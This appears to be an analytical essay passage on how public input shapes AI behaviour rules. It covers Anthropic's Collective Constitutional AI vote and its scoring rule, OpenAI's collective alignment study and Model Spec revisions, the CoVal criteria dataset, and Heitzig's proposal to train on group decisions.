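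The 2026 paper is an essay by members of the same team, not a new experiment. They argue that AI mediation could make deliberation possible for far more people, since the machine writes a statement in seconds and a human mediator needs several minutes. They also identify the simulated election as the part of the system that matters most for fairness. It contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements, and designers can change its rules, for example to give dissenters more weight. Setting those rules is a political choice, made in code that participants never see. The only replication the essay describes is the team's own, a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample, in which groups again converged and tended to move in the same direction on some controversial issues.

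Critics doubt that a mediator should aim for endorsement at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to be steered towards consensus. The paper concludes from such criticism that participants should be able to trace how their contributions were used in a statement, and to contest it.

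People can endorse a statement because it is vague, which makes it a poor guide for training a chatbot. Both Ada and Ines might accept "the chatbot should put patients' safety first", since Ada thinks safety requires withholding the schedule and Ines thinks it requires giving one. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but specific principles were better for steering its finer behaviour. Organisers could test a draft by asking panellists to apply it to a few real requests. If panellists agree on the wording but disagree about the replies, they haven't yet agreed on behaviour that a model could learn.

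### Writing a constitution by vote

Constitutional AI is a training method that starts from written principles. A model reads two replies to a request along with a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the reply that better fits the principle. Its choices serve as preference data. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), one advantage of this method is that the public can read and debate the principles, which is hardly possible with thousands of separate choices by annotators.

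In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the American public to write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 adults used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

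The organisers started the vote with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Moderators later cut the total to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. The reason is sound, but the public never got to vote on the statement.

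Participants could read one another's statements but not the reasons for them, and the organisers never showed them the results and asked them to vote again. The constitution therefore records their first answers, as most preference data does. A Delphi panel or deliberative poll could have supplied the principles instead, without changing the later steps.

### How the votes became principles

The organisers didn't simply take the statements with the most votes. Software first sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

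score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 95 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B supported would score only about 0.29. With the published group sizes of 708 and 386, it would have had 72 per cent support overall. (Those sizes add up to 1,094, more than the stated number of participants.)

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, which made the two constitutions easier to compare. The lowest score among the statements they included was 0.723, but nobody had decided beforehand that this was enough agreement.

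*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is a kind of majority rule, but the objection is only partly fair. To score 0.723, a statement needed at least 72.3 per cent support in each group, so opponents making up 28 per cent of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could keep it out. The rule is better described as a veto for sizeable minorities, though it didn't give them a way to get their own views included.

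The public constitution therefore gives the least guidance on the questions that divide people most. If 60 per cent wanted chatbots to give antidepressant schedules and 40 per cent wanted them not to, neither position could come close to the threshold. The trained model would still have to answer, using principles written about other things. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model. A panel's judgement would be most useful for resolving those conflicts, since almost everyone wants a chatbot to be both helpful and safe, and disagreement starts when a request forces a choice between the two.

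About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Compared with Anthropic's, its principles tended to describe what a chatbot should do rather than what it should avoid.

### Two models that differed only in their constitutions

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human preference data on helpfulness. Any systematic difference between the two models should therefore come from the constitutions.

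| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| "Harmfulness" rating | 0 | 22 |

The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large drop for disability. That fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, although researchers have criticised such tests for measuring bias poorly.

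The last row is ambiguous. The paper's table labels the rating harmfulness, which would make the public model safer, but the text labels the same numbers harmlessness, which would make it less safe, and then describes them as a difference in helpfulness. The gap is small either way, since a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

The two models sometimes behaved quite differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, the public model appeared to decline more often than the other, and its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to favour evidence on factual questions and to stay out of disputes about opinion.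 If so, a constitution written by the public made the model's answers to political questions less like the public's own, which makes sense if people don't want a chatbot to share their politics.

The moon-landing example comes from prompts the researchers wrote to bring out differences, so it doesn't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. No test directly measured whether the public model followed its constitution. In some comparisons, the researchers quoted a principle to each model and found that the public model tended to agree with it, but a model that agrees accuracy matters can still make things up.

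### What OpenAI changed after asking the public

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* described how about 1,000 people in 19 countries had judged replies to requests where people's values differ. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests, explained the rankings, and rated or wrote criteria for a good reply. They didn't read the Spec or discuss anything with one another.

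To find out whether people agreed with the Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure partly depends on the model. GPT-5 had already learned from human preference data, so it may have predicted what people would like even where the Spec was unclear.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and lists this as a limitation of the study.

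The company accepted some proposals and not others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models, reports that OpenAI clarified its rule on political content but declined to allow political messages tailored to particular groups, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. Comparing the versions of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in February and OpenAI (2025) published in October shows what became of these points:

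| Topic | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion for a general audience | Allowed | Allowed, in clearer words and on any political topic |
| Political messages tailored to a person or group | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Erotica | Forbidden, except in contexts such as science or creative work | Almost the same wording |
| Criticism of pseudoscience | No example in the section on hateful content | New example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" |

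The first row is the best-documented case here of public input changing a company's rules. LLMBase quoted the new wording in August, before it appeared in the Spec. But the change is a clarification, and both versions contain the same example of a user who asks for a speech in favour of a candidate and gets one. A model that correctly followed the February text would have needed little change. The new example about conversion therapy matches one of the areas of disagreement, though the October Spec doesn't give its source.

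OpenAI did not change its rules on the two subjects where participants reportedly wanted different ones. It had a reasonable argument for caution, since people who judge one reply at a time may not think about what happens when millions of users can request personalised propaganda. But this is also a reason to use deliberation, where somebody could have raised the point and participants could have answered again. OpenAI says that more deliberation and expert input are needed before it makes larger changes.

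### From rankings to reasons

The company then published the criteria participants had written, in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 of them, covering 986 requests. One version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria. For example, on a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, and it omits both of these.

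The researchers tested whether the criteria predicted people's choices between new replies. Individuals preferred the reply that scored better on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The crowd ranked that reply higher in about 75 per cent of pairs. Averages are easier to predict than individual choices, so a developer who looked only at the crowd figure would underestimate how many people the criteria fail to satisfy.

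Participants never saw the criteria others wrote. Showing everyone these criteria and asking them to rate the replies again would make the exercise close to a Delphi panel, with little extra work.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what current models do. Models can also fall short of it because training taught them something unintended or didn't cover a situation. To find such gaps, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and it reports that newer models comply better.

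These tests check whether a model follows the Spec, and the 80 per cent figure is an estimate of how closely the Spec matches public opinion. Neither shows that public input changed a model. To show that, OpenAI would need something like Anthropic's pair of models, one trained with the change and one without it.

### Training on group decisions

A constitution conveys a group's position to a model in writing. Heitzig's *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)* proposes that groups instead decide on the chatbot's replies directly. For each request, every member of a group assesses every possible reply. A voting tool called vodle turns these assessments into probabilities that represent how often the group would want the chatbot to give each reply. These group decisions, rather than individual labels, train a model of collective preferences, which then guides the chatbot's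 training.

The difference matters most when a compromise is available. In the video-game example, six annotators preferred a refusal and four preferred the enthusiastic reply. Suppose a third reply offers ideas for overthrowing the government of an invented country. All ten annotators rank it second and would accept it, but each side finds the other's favourite unacceptable. In pairwise votes, the refusal beats each of the others six to four, so a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on individual labels would rank it first. A voting tool designed to find widely acceptable replies could choose the third.

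A voting rule that returned only a winner would discard how close the vote was, as majority labels do. Heitzig's probabilities can keep that information, but the chatbot would then choose its answer partly by chance.

The outline includes no experiments, and the number of assessments required is an obvious obstacle. If twenty people assessed four replies to each of 10,000 requests, they would make 800,000 assessments before any discussion. A developer could instead reserve group decisions for a few hundred disputed requests and use written principles for the rest. The outline is also compatible with deliberation, since a group could discuss the replies between a first and a final assessment.

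### Which companies have acted on the results?

A company can support public input without changing anything, so it helps to separate what companies have documented from what they have only said:

| Company | Kind of input | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Statements and votes, 2023 | A research model trained on the results, and one principle in a released model |
| OpenAI | Individual rankings, 2025 | Clearer wording in the Model Spec |
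| OpenAI | Earlier pilot studies, by February 2025 | A general statement that they influenced some changes |
| Meta | Deliberative polls since 2023 | A promise to report on how they affect its decisions |
| Microsoft, Cohere and others | Shared deliberative poll, 2025 | Participation |

Anthropic's principle on respect for disability rights is the clearest case. Its Claude 3 model card (March 2024) says that the company added the principle and that it came from the Collective Constitutional AI research. OpenAI's pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, are harder to assess. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says they directly informed some modifications.

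All the documented changes came from exercises in which people voted or ranked replies individually. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and the other companies behind the deliberative polls do not appear to have publicly reported any specific change they made to a model because of a poll. They may have made changes privately. A poll may also have confirmed what a company already planned to do, in which case its influence would not be visible.

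Outsiders would have trouble detecting a change at most companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) listed no detailed specification of model behaviour for Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI or three Chinese developers. Without a published specification, outsiders can't compare a company's rules before and after a forum, as they can with the two versions of OpenAI's Spec.

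Some results can be acted on without training the model. The firmest finding of Meta's 2023 forum was that participants came to oppose chatbots using past conversations without telling users. Meta could respond by adding a notice and a delete button, and anyone with an account could check whether it had.
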